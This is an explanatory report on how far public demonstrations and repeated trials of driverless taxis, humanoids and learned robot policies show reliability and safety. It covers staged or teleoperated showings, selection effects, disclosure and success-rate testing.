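# Robot autonomy demonstrations and the evidence needed before robots work near people

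## Autonomous robots, demonstrations and safety assurance: the basic ideas

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for some stretch of time without a person steering it. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people) are examples. The industry uses the term "physical AI" when learned models choose most of the movements. The public encounters these machines mainly through demonstrations, in the form of videos, staged events and pilot services. The company chooses the conditions, the timing and what to show. Safety assurance means building justified confidence, before and during use, that a machine's risk is acceptably low.

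In February 2026 Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that makes learned models for robots, published a continuous shot of a robot folding laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. The robot came from Weave, which also builds laundry-folding robots for homes. A parent thinking of buying one would want to know whether it could fold shirts every day with a three-year-old on the floor beside it. The parent could not learn this from the video or from the figures Weave published with it, which measure only folding, by counting missed grasps and the times a remote specialist had to step in to get a presentable fold.

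### Capability, reliability and safety

A demonstration of a robot folding a shirt can blur claims about capability, reliability and safety. Capability means the robot can fold the shirt under some conditions, and has done so at least once. Reliability is how often it succeeds when asked. Safety depends on how often the robot hurts people and how badly.

A genuine recording of a robot completing a task shows that it can do the task, but measuring its reliability requires counting every attempt, including failures. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the humanoid maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. This completion rate doesn't establish whether the robots are safe, because the other 44% could all be harmless failures, such as crumpled towels and half-made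 beds, or could include a few in which a robot fell onto a sofa with someone on it.

Reliability and safety are separate qualities in a robot. A small padded arm, bolted to a table and with a motor too weak to bruise a finger, is unreliable if it drops every second towel, but it is close to harmless. A strong arm that folds 999 towels in 1,000 is reliable, but it is dangerous if it swings at full speed even when a child has reached into the pile. Making a robot safer can also reduce how much work it completes, since a robot that halts whenever a person comes near will finish fewer loads.

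Companies also publish autonomy percentages, which measure how much of the work ran without human help. Ultra, a warehouse-robot company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, reported 96.4% autonomy over a full shift of order packing. That figure does not show what would have happened in the remaining 3.6% if nobody had been there to help.

### The companies

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, makes sensors and software that drive cars. It uses them to run a taxi service, which members of the public hail by app and ride with nobody at the wheel. By September 2026 the service was carrying riders in 14 cities. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October, and its reported target is 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's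 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle.

Tesla sells electric cars, runs a taxi service called Robotaxi and is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. The taxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By December 2026 a crowd-sourced tracker listed more than 1,300, including some Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. It also runs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but didn't say whether the total included supervised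 driving. Three months earlier it had announced one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), so the two totals may not measure the same thing. Elon Musk told investors on 21 October that early production of Optimus had begun on a line designed to make a million robots a year (Palihapitiya, 2026, *Physical AI*). That figure is the line's intended capacity and doesn't show how many robots are at work.

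Physical Intelligence makes models for other companies' robots. Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded it in 2024. Its partners use the models to fold laundry, pack orders and, in Utah, run a wheel loader with no operator inside. In October 2026 the company opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the company was then in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet.

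Four makers of robot bodies will also matter in this report. Agility Robotics, now listed on Nasdaq, makes the humanoid Digit, which the company Asylon is to test in US Air Force aircraft inspections, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Figure, in California, has tried its humanoids in a BMW factory and in homes. 1X has taken pre-orders for robots meant to work alongside people, as Koetsier (2026) notes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Unitree, in China, sells four-legged robots and comparatively cheap humanoids, many of them to research laboratories.

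### How a robot policy learns

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example.

It begins with people. An operator guides the robot's arms through a task while a computer records, moment by moment, the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands to the motors. (Roboticists call such a recording a demonstration too, but it has nothing to do with a company's public showing.) Training starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, and adds a smaller network that produces movements. Together they hold about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The adjustment approximately maximises the average, over all the recordings, of

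log π(a | o, C)

where *o* is what the robot's cameras and joints have just registered, *C* is the instruction with any other context, *a* is the stretch of movement that came next in the recording, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that movement. Training, in other words, makes the recorded movements more probable in situations like those in which they occurred. No term in the expression stands for harm. The policy will move gently around people only so far as something in its training or its instructions leads it to.

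π0.7 outputs 50 small commands at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then π0.7 computes a new set from new images. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they get a new set two or three times a second.

Careful human examples lack mistakes and recoveries, so the company also trains the model on recordings of earlier versions attempting tasks, including failures and moments when a person corrected the robot. Some of these recordings come from reinforcement learning, a method in which the policy tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 to raise the success rates and speed of a model called π*0.6. A policy trained on both good and bad attempts could learn an average of the two, so people grade the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes. When the robot is in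 use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues trained versions without the grades, or without the recordings of practice, performance fell on tasks such as making espresso and building boxes. Specifying no mistakes steers the policy towards movements that resemble well-graded ones, but it cannot rule out any movement.

Engineers cannot check that a learned policy is safe simply by inspecting its program. In a conventional machine, an engineer can often find the line that matters, such as "if the gate opens, cut power to the motor". A learned policy's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which are the same whether the robot is handling shirts or saucepans. The arms' movements depend on the policy's 5 billion numbers, and no engineer can yet tell from them what will happen when a child's hand is lying on a shirt sleeve.

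A robot policy can succeed or fail unexpectedly. π0.7 folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry recordings, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). But Ai and colleagues describe how a policy can also copy a habit from its training data and ignore its instructions. They tested for this by asking a robot to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, the reverse of every recording it had learned from. π0.7 did far better than its predecessors. The researchers concede, however, that their training data is so broad that they find it hard to say how new a test instruction is. If the builders cannot easily measure that, a buyer can hardly judge how much a particular living room differs from anything in the training data.

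The remaining option is to test the robot, and to test it again after each change. Developers working with Physical Intelligence's models repeatedly collect human examples, train the model, try the robot, and use its failures to choose what to record next. The company also expects to update the underlying models rapidly. Each update produces a different policy, so the old policy's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

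### Where the machine works, and who is in control

Any claim about reliability or safety holds for an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which a machine is designed to work. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain". Waymo's service in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026. In Dallas in August 2026, anyone could hail a ride on city streets, but Waymo had not yet begun fully autonomous tests on the freeways. The company widens its domain in steps, first with a specialist behind the wheel, then with employees riding without one, and then with the public. San Diego and Tampa were about to enter the employee stage in July 2026 and were open to everyone by mid-October.

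The conditions a robot meets in a home are much harder to limit in this way. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers, as saying that a household robot would face children, pets, clutter, half-hidden objects and changing light. Cass has a commercial interest here, but the list is fair. A taxi company can keep its cars off freeways until it has tested them there, but the maker of a home robot cannot exclude small children from the homes where it will work.

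SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its document J3016. The levels describe how the work is divided between person and system.

| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all of it; the system may warn or briefly brake |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, and a person does the rest |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; a person supervises throughout |
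| 3 | The system drives within its domain; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | The system drives within its domain and handles its own failures, with no person needed to take over |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a person could drive |

Under the J3016 standard, Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4, and a Tesla whose owner must watch the road is at level 2. The levels don't measure how well a car drives, and a bad level 4 car could crash more often than a good level 2 car with an attentive driver. J3016 covers only road vehicles. Robot makers have no equally settled scale, so "autonomous" has a looser meaning in their announcements.

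The kind of remote help a machine receives also matters. In remote driving, or teleoperation, a person controls the machine's movements from a distance. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, and the machine keeps control of its own movements. Suppose a taxi stops behind a parked lorry. A remote assistant might confirm that the car may use the opposite lane, but the car would still determine when the lane is clear. A remote driver would steer round the lorry while watching a screen, so a slow or broken connection would itself be a danger. A successful trip under remote driving is evidence about the person's skill at least as much as the machine's ability.

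Robots have both arrangements. In work by Ai and colleagues, people coached π0.7 in words through each step of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the policy made every movement. This is close to remote assistance, except that the coach may be in the room. An intervention is any human act that corrects, resets or takes over from the machine during a task. So a buyer cannot tell from a bare count of interventions, such as Weave's, whether the specialist took control of the arms or only picked the next step.

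### Hazard, risk and assurance

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot iron, a pinching joint or a heavy humanoid that may fall over. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A humanoid locked in an empty room is still a hazard, but the risk is almost zero until someone opens the door.

Some invented numbers show how the two parts interact. Suppose a home robot folds two loads of laundry a day, or 730 a year. If it pinches a finger once in 1,000 loads, a household can expect a pinch about every 16 months and will soon know of the problem. If it falls on a child once in a million loads, the same household would wait about 1,400 years on average, so its owner is unlikely to learn of the danger from experience. Yet across 100,000 homes, these robots would fall on about 73 children a year. Demonstrations and customer satisfaction are therefore unlikely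 to reveal rare, severe harms.

Safety assurance has to deal with both kinds before many people are exposed, and to keep checking afterwards. How low a risk is low enough is partly a judgement about what people will accept, so measurement alone can't settle it. For humanoids, the safety research and standards are also incomplete. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while work on key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

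The evidence starts with what companies choose to show and with repeated trials of learned behaviour. Statistical theory is then used to work out how much operation is needed to show that serious harm is rare, and driverless taxis provide crash rates, investigations and recalls to compare with that requirement. Humanoid and mobile robots have less extensive records, from workplaces and homes. Engineers also test contact, falling and stopping, using performance levels to grade how dependable a protective function must be, and simulate hazardous scenarios. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and legal approvals may depend on them.

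## What company demonstrations show and leave out

Google and Tesla both released striking demonstrations of self-driving cars in the 2010s. Police officers, journalists and a Tesla engineer testifying under oath have since described how some of them worked, so readers can compare what the public saw with what happened. Demonstrations of humanoid robots have raised many of the same questions since 2024.

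### Two early showings of self-driving cars

In 2012 Google posted a video of Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sitting behind the wheel while one of its cars drove itself to a fast-food restaurant for a taco. The journalist Danny Sullivan asked the local police how the trip had worked and reported their answers in MarTech's *Blind Man Is First “Driver” Of Google’s Self-Driving Car*. Police cars drove in front of and behind the car for the whole trip of about a mile. A licensed driver in the passenger seat had an emergency stop button and could control the car through a computer. The route was already programmed into the car, including the turn into the restaurant, which the car would not ordinarily have known how to make. Google told Sullivan that the trip was an exception to its normal tests, in which two engineers sat in the front.

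Three years later Google took most of these supports away. On 20 October 2015 (Waymo, 2023), Mahan rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a small prototype called Firefly. According to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), there was no test driver, police escort or closed course. The car handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across oncoming traffic. InsideHook reports that the ride lasted ten minutes. According to Bailiwick Express, the company had spent six months analysing its technology before allowing the ride.

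Firefly had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard could have driven it. The ride therefore proved that a car could carry a member of the public through ordinary traffic without a driver on board. But a car that crashed on one ride in every hundred would still have had a 99% chance of completing Mahan's ride without a crash. Waymo's account omits how many practice runs the cars had made on those streets and what mistakes they made there.

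Google also waited 14 months to announce the ride. KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) records that the announcement came in December 2016, on the day the company introduced Waymo as a business. A company that waits that long to announce a success could also have kept quiet about a failure, though nothing suggests that Google did. In the meantime, its fleet drove another million miles with test drivers on board, so Google evidently didn't treat one good ride as a reason to remove them.

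Waymo's later claims are statistical. *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), co-written by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, cites more than 15 million rider-only miles and an injury rate 3.5 times lower than that of human drivers. A comparison with human drivers can be unfair in several ways, but outsiders can argue about the mileage and the benchmark because both are stated, whereas they could do little with Mahan's ride except believe it or not.

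Tesla released its film in October 2016. A Model X drives through suburban and city streets and along a highway, stopping at a red light and then moving off. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the car drove itself with "no human input at all". Both quotations appear in Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023).

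In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the team had made the film, in a deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. Based on his testimony, Reuters reported that Tesla had staged the film to show abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one. On test runs along the route, the car had made mistakes and crashed into a fence. Neither Tesla nor Musk ever mentioned this in the film or in public (Fortune, 2023). The car had also relied on a 3D map of a route chosen in advance, according to *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked*.

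Elluswamy also defended the film, testifying that its intent was not to portray accurately what customers could get in 2016 but "to portray what was possible to build into the system". A company can reasonably film a prototype, but the caption was in the present tense and did not mention a prototype, so viewers could not tell that the software on sale was unable to do the same. SiliconANGLE's *Engineer testifies Tesla faked video of Model X driving itself in 2016* (2023) calls the film a fake. "Staged" fits the reported testimony better, which describes a prepared route and a run chosen from several, not a person secretly steering.

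### Robots with people behind them

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event on 10 October 2024, Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video", according to PC Gamer. He said the robots would walk among the guests and serve drinks at the bar, and they did. Tesla did not announce that people were helping the robots. When a guest asked the robot behind the bar whether it was under remote control, the voice from the robot replied that it was "assisted by a human" and not yet fully autonomous. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* describes this exchange and reports that each robot had a Tesla employee with a signalling device nearby.

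Judging from later accounts, software probably kept the robots upright and walking, while people out of sight supplied at least some of the gestures and conversation. Robert Scoble, who attended, wrote that an engineer had told him AI was running the robots when they walked, according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. Xataka On relays a Bloomberg report that people remotely controlled some of the robots' capabilities. Haste may have been the reason for the remote control. Fortune (2025) cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that Musk had made a late request for robots to be included in an event about taxis.

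Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas was disappointed and found no "significant progress" in the robots. That is a little harsh on the hardware, since walking through a crowd and handing over a cup are real achievements for a two-legged machine, even if a person is controlling its hands. But the event gave guests almost no evidence of whether Optimus could decide for itself where to put the cup. Tesla responded a week later with a video on X about the robot's capabilities, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). Such a video could show that Optimus had some autonomous skills, but not which of its movements at the bar had been autonomous.

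1X was more open about remote control when it launched its home robot NEO on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch film showed the robot doing chores around a house, and 1X told buyers they could book a company employee to guide NEO remotely through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern tested the robot for the *Wall Street Journal*, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it in every task she saw. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

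Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, answered that NEO would do most household jobs by itself when deliveries began in 2026, though the quality might lag at first. 1X also promised owners some control over when an operator could connect and see into their homes. So 1X disclosed that a person might help, but buyers could not tell from the launch film how much of the robot's present ability came from that person, which Stern's test showed.

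Physical Intelligence commonly labels its clips as autonomous and gives the playback speed. Those two labels would have prevented much of the confusion over Optimus. They don't show how many takes the company filmed, but it often addresses this by publishing success rates next to the videos. The laundromat recording of February 2026 is one continuous shot, so mistakes such as a dropped shirt could not be edited out.

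In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published results from a "Robot Olympics", a set of household tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson rather than by the company. The tasks included getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock the right way out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot could not attempt one task as set, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt. A company choosing its own tasks would probably have left that one out. The test was still limited, because the company knew the tasks beforehand and trained its model on examples of them.

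### Optimus in 2026 and the apple test

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk argued on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call that many humanoid demonstrations look impressive but run scripted routines that would fail in the real world. Musk promised to release a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. In November he again promised a video, this time within two months, and described the coming demonstration as "authentic". 宋 (2026), in *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频*, interprets "authentic" as meaning no fixed script, no remote control and no ideal setting. 宋 also reports that people had remotely helped with parts of earlier Optimus clips, including one of laundry folding.

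At Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December, Musk still gave no date for unveiling the third version of the Optimus robot, which was by then about eight months late, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

Tesla's latest demonstration was much more modest than the one Musk had promised. On 5 and 6 December 2026 the company put an Optimus on a stand beside an ice rink at Battersea Power Station in London. Its event page offered a "real-life Optimus robot" and a chance to take a selfie. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026), which relies on other sites' reports of posts by Tesla enthusiasts, describes the robot waving and handling objects on a table. The robot was probably an older version, V2.5. After "We, Robot", a visitor would first want to know whether software or a person was moving the arms, but the account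 gives no information about this.

To promote the stand, Tesla's British branch posted a video of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, placing the last card on a house of cards and lifting a raspberry without crushing it. In *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, 박 (2026) presumes that this was a concept video, which illustrates what Tesla hopes to build. If so, it isn't evidence that the hand can do any of these tasks. A one-word label would have told viewers whether they were watching a concept or a working hand.

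Musk also proposed a test at a conference on 18 November, saying that merely moving the table would disrupt a humanoid asked to pick up an apple from it. Five days later Brett Adcock, the chief executive of Figure, replied with a video. In it, the company's Figure 03 robot picks up an apple and puts it down, someone moves the table with the apple on it, and the robot picks the apple up again when asked. Adcock said the robot was fully autonomous and had no specific training for the scene. Müller points out in *Figure AI* that Musk had not specified whether the table should move while the robot was already reaching.

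The test's difficulty depends on when the table moves. If it moves between attempts, a robot can pass by taking one picture, working out where the apple is and reaching for that spot with its cameras off. To succeed when the table moves during the reach, the robot has to keep tracking the apple and correcting its movement. This second ability matters much more around people, because a child may put a hand in the way while the robot is moving. Figure's video is good evidence against the claim that its robot only replays fixed movements, but it doesn't show whether the robot can correct a reach already under way.

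### Five ways a true recording can mislead

The first is selection. Suppose that a policy completes a task 60% of the time, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that five takes all fail is 0.4 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance of at least one clean take is

1 − 0.4^5 = 0.98976

or about 99%. More generally, a policy with success rate *p* gives at least one clean take in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

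| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 5 takes | 20 takes | 100 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A company whose robot fails nine times in ten will probably get a usable clip within an afternoon. With enough patience, it will get one even if the robot fails 99 times in 100.

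A selected clip barely helps a viewer tell a good robot from a mediocre one. Suppose one robot succeeds 95% of the time and another 60%. If each company films five takes and publishes the best, both will almost certainly have a clean one to publish, and the better robot is only 1.01 times as likely to have one. If each company instead commits beforehand to publishing all five takes, the better robot is about 10 times as likely to show five clean ones (0.95^5 divided by 0.6^5). The extra information comes entirely from the commitment to publish every take, which requires no additional filming.

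The same arithmetic explains why long, uncut recordings deserve more trust. A robot with a 60% success rate per shirt would fold 20 in a row about once in 27,000 tries, too rarely for a company to get the recording just by retrying. A robot with a 95% success rate would manage it about once in three tries. These figures assume that each fold succeeds or fails independently, which is rarely quite true, since a misplaced basket can spoil every later fold. Still, the length of an unbroken run puts some limit on how low the robot's success rate could be.

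A prepared scene misleads in a different way, because the company may have repeated the task many times in the same place. Tesla had mapped its 2016 route, and Google had programmed the turn into the restaurant. With a learned policy, the preparation is harder to see. Its developers may have recorded hundreds of human examples at the same table, with the same cups and lamp, before filming the robot. None of this is dishonest in itself. A taxi company that maps every street it serves can fairly film its cars on those streets. Viewers are misled only if they assume the machine would do as well in a place where its developers had never worked.

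Undisclosed human help can take milder forms than remote driving. Someone may untangle the laundry between shots or tell the robot which step comes next. Human help can also make a robot look safer, as well as more skilled. An operator driving a robot's arms behind a bar also watches for guests who lean across it. A viewer who sees the arms stop in time may credit the robot with caution that came entirely from the operator and will be missing when the robot works without one.

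Playback speed is easier to correct for if the company gives it. At five times normal speed, five minutes of loading a dishwasher fits into one minute. This makes the robot look more useful than it is and hides a safety problem. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm that actually moved five times as fast would hit things with 25 times the energy. A slow robot's success doesn't show that a fast one would keep its grip on the plates, let alone be safe to stand next to.

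The last way is to choose a task that suits the machine. A company might try 30 chores and film the three that work. This works because viewers judge a task by how hard it would be for a person. Fortune reported that in October 2025 Musk described the movements in a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". A robot doing a good high kick looks very advanced because few people can do one, but a robot kicking the air touches only the floor and deals with no unfamiliar objects. Turning a sock the right way out is harder for a robot, though most six-year-olds can do it, because soft cloth changes shape at every touch. Roboticists call this mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for robots Moravec's paradox, after the researcher Hans Moravec.

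### What demonstrations can prove

A demonstration can still prove that a task is possible. A single genuine ride is enough to show that a car can carry a blind man through Austin without a driver. No number of failures would have proved it impossible, since the next attempt might have worked. Investors and engineers often need to know only that a task is possible, and they need to know it years before anyone could collect a useful failure rate.

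A demonstration proves more when the company gives up more choices about how it is run. If the company makes a single scheduled attempt in front of a live audience, it can't choose the best take. A robot with a 60% success rate then has a 40% chance of failing in public, and its makers know that when they agree to the event. Now that software can generate convincing video, a live audience can also help show that a demonstration was real. In October 2026, Tesla drove a prototype Roadster upside down along a curved ramp in Texas and launched it into the air. *Is the viral Tesla Roadster flying video AI-generated?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Musk told the crowd beforehand that Tesla needed an audience to prove the stunt was not AI.

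People watching a live demonstration can confirm what a robot did without knowing what controlled it. Guests at "We, Robot" stood next to the robots but couldn't see who was moving them. Live events may encourage hidden help, because a public failure is embarrassing and a remote operator is the easiest way to prevent one. A live demonstration is evidence of autonomy only if someone independent checks the control link or, better, switches it off.

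A demonstration is stronger evidence still when an outsider chooses the task. An early example is the Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers built a mock city on an abandoned air base, filled it with human drivers and autonomous cars, and set the tasks themselves. Dolgov, who took part, describes it as a toy version of the work that followed. A visitor to a robot company could similarly bring a bag of unwashed clothes and ask the robot for the third item down. The robot may well fail, but the visitor will learn from how it fails, such as whether it stops or keeps pulling when a sleeve has caught on someone's watch.

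Demonstrations are also becoming easier to make. Dolgov says in the 2024 interview that with current models a developer can have a great demo "almost out of the box", while the really hard problems are in the last 0.0001% of cases. A driverless ride in 2015 was evidence of many years of engineering, because nobody could have produced one without them. A newcomer with a good general-purpose model can now film something that looks much the same, so viewers can learn less about a company from a clean clip than they could ten years ago.

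### What a showing should disclose

A viewer needs the following facts to judge a recording or a live event:

- whether it is a recording of a real machine, and when the company made it;
- what controlled each part of the movement (a learned policy, a fixed script or a person), and whether any person was driving or only advising;
- how many times the company attempted the task in that setting, how the failed attempts ended, and whether it decided before or after filming which ones to publish;
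- the playback speed, and where the cuts are;
- which version of the hardware and software was in use, and whether customers can get it;
- what the company had prepared, including maps, practice runs and training examples from the same room or with the same objects;
- who chose the task, and how long beforehand the company knew of it;
- how close people came to the machine, and whether anyone held a stop button or used it.

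Most of this fits in a caption. An invented example for a laundry robot might read: "We filmed this in May with the model now on sale. The robot ran a learned policy, and nobody controlled it remotely. The video plays at normal speed and has no cuts. It shows the fourth of six attempts, two of which ended with a shirt on the floor. We had never recorded in this laundromat before, and a customer brought the clothes. An employee stood two metres away with a stop button and pressed it once, on the second attempt, when a child reached into the basket."

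## Repeated trials of learned robot behaviour

If a company decides beforehand to publish every attempt, its demonstration becomes an experiment. Roboticists test learned policies in roughly this way, running one policy on one task many times and counting both successes and failures. The resulting success rates are much better evidence of reliability than a video, though they can be less precise than they look.

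### How a trial works

The tester first freezes the policy, so that nobody retrains it during the trials, and defines the task precisely. In Physical Intelligence's box-building tests, for example, the robot starts with a flat sheet of cardboard and has 600 seconds to turn it into a finished box on a stack. The tester then varies the starting scene, perhaps by turning the sheet or moving the crate, because if the scene were always the same, a policy could succeed by repeating one memorised movement. Somebody has to reset the table after each trial, which makes testing on real robots slow.

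Some testers record only success or failure, while others give credit for partial progress, and the two scores can differ a lot. Making a double espresso takes the company's robot about seven steps, from picking up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) to serving the cup. If the robot completes six steps and then drops the cup, the trial counts as a failure under the first method but scores 86% under the second, if the steps count equally.

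Speed matters too, so testers often report throughput, the number of successes per hour. A policy that succeeds in 90% of one-minute attempts completes 54 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds in 60% of half-minute attempts completes 72 but drops far more things. A buyer therefore needs both the success rate and the throughput.

Testers also need a rule for scoring trials in which an operator intervenes. If an operator untangles a sleeve and the robot then finishes the fold, one tester may record a success with one intervention and another may record a failure. Either choice is reasonable if the tester set the rule before the trials and reports it.

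### From new homes to compounding errors

Physical Intelligence released its first general-purpose policy, π0, in October 2024 as a prototype. π0.5 followed in April 2025, and the company said it could control a mobile robot to clean up a kitchen or bedroom the robot had never been in. Ai and colleagues later compared π0.5 and its successor π0.6 with π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions and measured the percentage it followed correctly. π0.7 did much better than both older models, so following instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen is evidently a separate skill from being able to work there.

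Long tasks are hard for another reason, which is that errors compound. Suppose a chore has 50 steps, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the chore. The chance of finishing is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. To finish 95% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. It could also reach 95% by noticing and repairing nine slips in ten, since only one step in 1,000 would then do lasting damage. Learning to recover can therefore be worth as much as a tenfold cut in errors.

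This calculation treats the steps as independent, and real robots can do worse. Physical Intelligence explains in *π*0.6* (2025) that a small mistake, such as a gripper in slightly the wrong place, creates a scene a little different from anything in the training recordings, which makes the policy more likely to make a bigger mistake. The company says that imitating people can get a robot to succeed about half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

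### π*0.6: learning from practice

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by letting the robot practise. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over the arms when something goes wrong. A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing, and the researchers use it to mark which movements brought the robot closer to success. These marks work much like the quality grades in π0.7's training.

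The second network learns from a simple score. An attempt loses one point for each moment it lasts, and many more at the end if it fails. The quickest success therefore gets the best score, and a dangerous swing of the arm loses no extra points if the attempt still succeeds.

An earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), defines success for each task:

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit |
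|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | The robot takes one item from a basket, folds it and stacks it | 200 seconds |
| Diverse laundry | It folds and stacks the test item, a button-up shirt | 500 seconds |
| Collar test | It folds one T-shirt correctly with the collar facing up | 200 seconds |
| Double espresso | It completes every step without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee | 200 seconds |
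| Box assembly | It turns a flat sheet into a finished, stacked box | 600 seconds |

After practice, the success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. On diverse laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time, and two rounds of practice raised throughput by about 50%. Each of those rounds took 300 attempts across four robots. Box assembly took 960 attempts per round, and an expert intervened in 360 of them. These counts cover only practice attempts, so they don't show how precise the final success rates are.

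Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, which is a milder failure than spilling hot coffee. In the collar test, the researchers tried to remove one particular fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. So a company can train away a fault that it has found and can reproduce, at least with one shirt in one position. The method helps less with faults that nobody has seen yet.

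The company also ran the robot for long sessions. Amin and colleagues report that it made espresso drinks continuously for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. According to the company's post, the espresso session ran from 5.30am to 11.30pm. That is 18 hours, so the day may have included breaks. In the same post, the company reports that the robot folded 50 different items in the home, and assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

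### π0.7: familiar and unfamiliar tasks

π0.7, released in April 2026, was still the newest model the company had named by mid-October. It roughly matched the π*0.6 policies, although the company had trained each of those for a single task. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. A household whose appliances are unlike those in the recordings should probably expect something nearer the lower range.

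Loading the air fryer was one of the unseen tasks. Ai and colleagues report that without a coach, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but never finished. The researchers then used the instructions from coached attempts to train a planner to issue the steps, and the robot worked about as well with this planner as with the live coach.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten experienced operators at folding shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. π0.7 had no laundry recordings from these arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of remote-control practice on various robots and had folded shirts with lighter arms, but never with these. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. The policy therefore did about as well as people using an awkward machine for the first time, which is a much lower standard than a person folding by hand.

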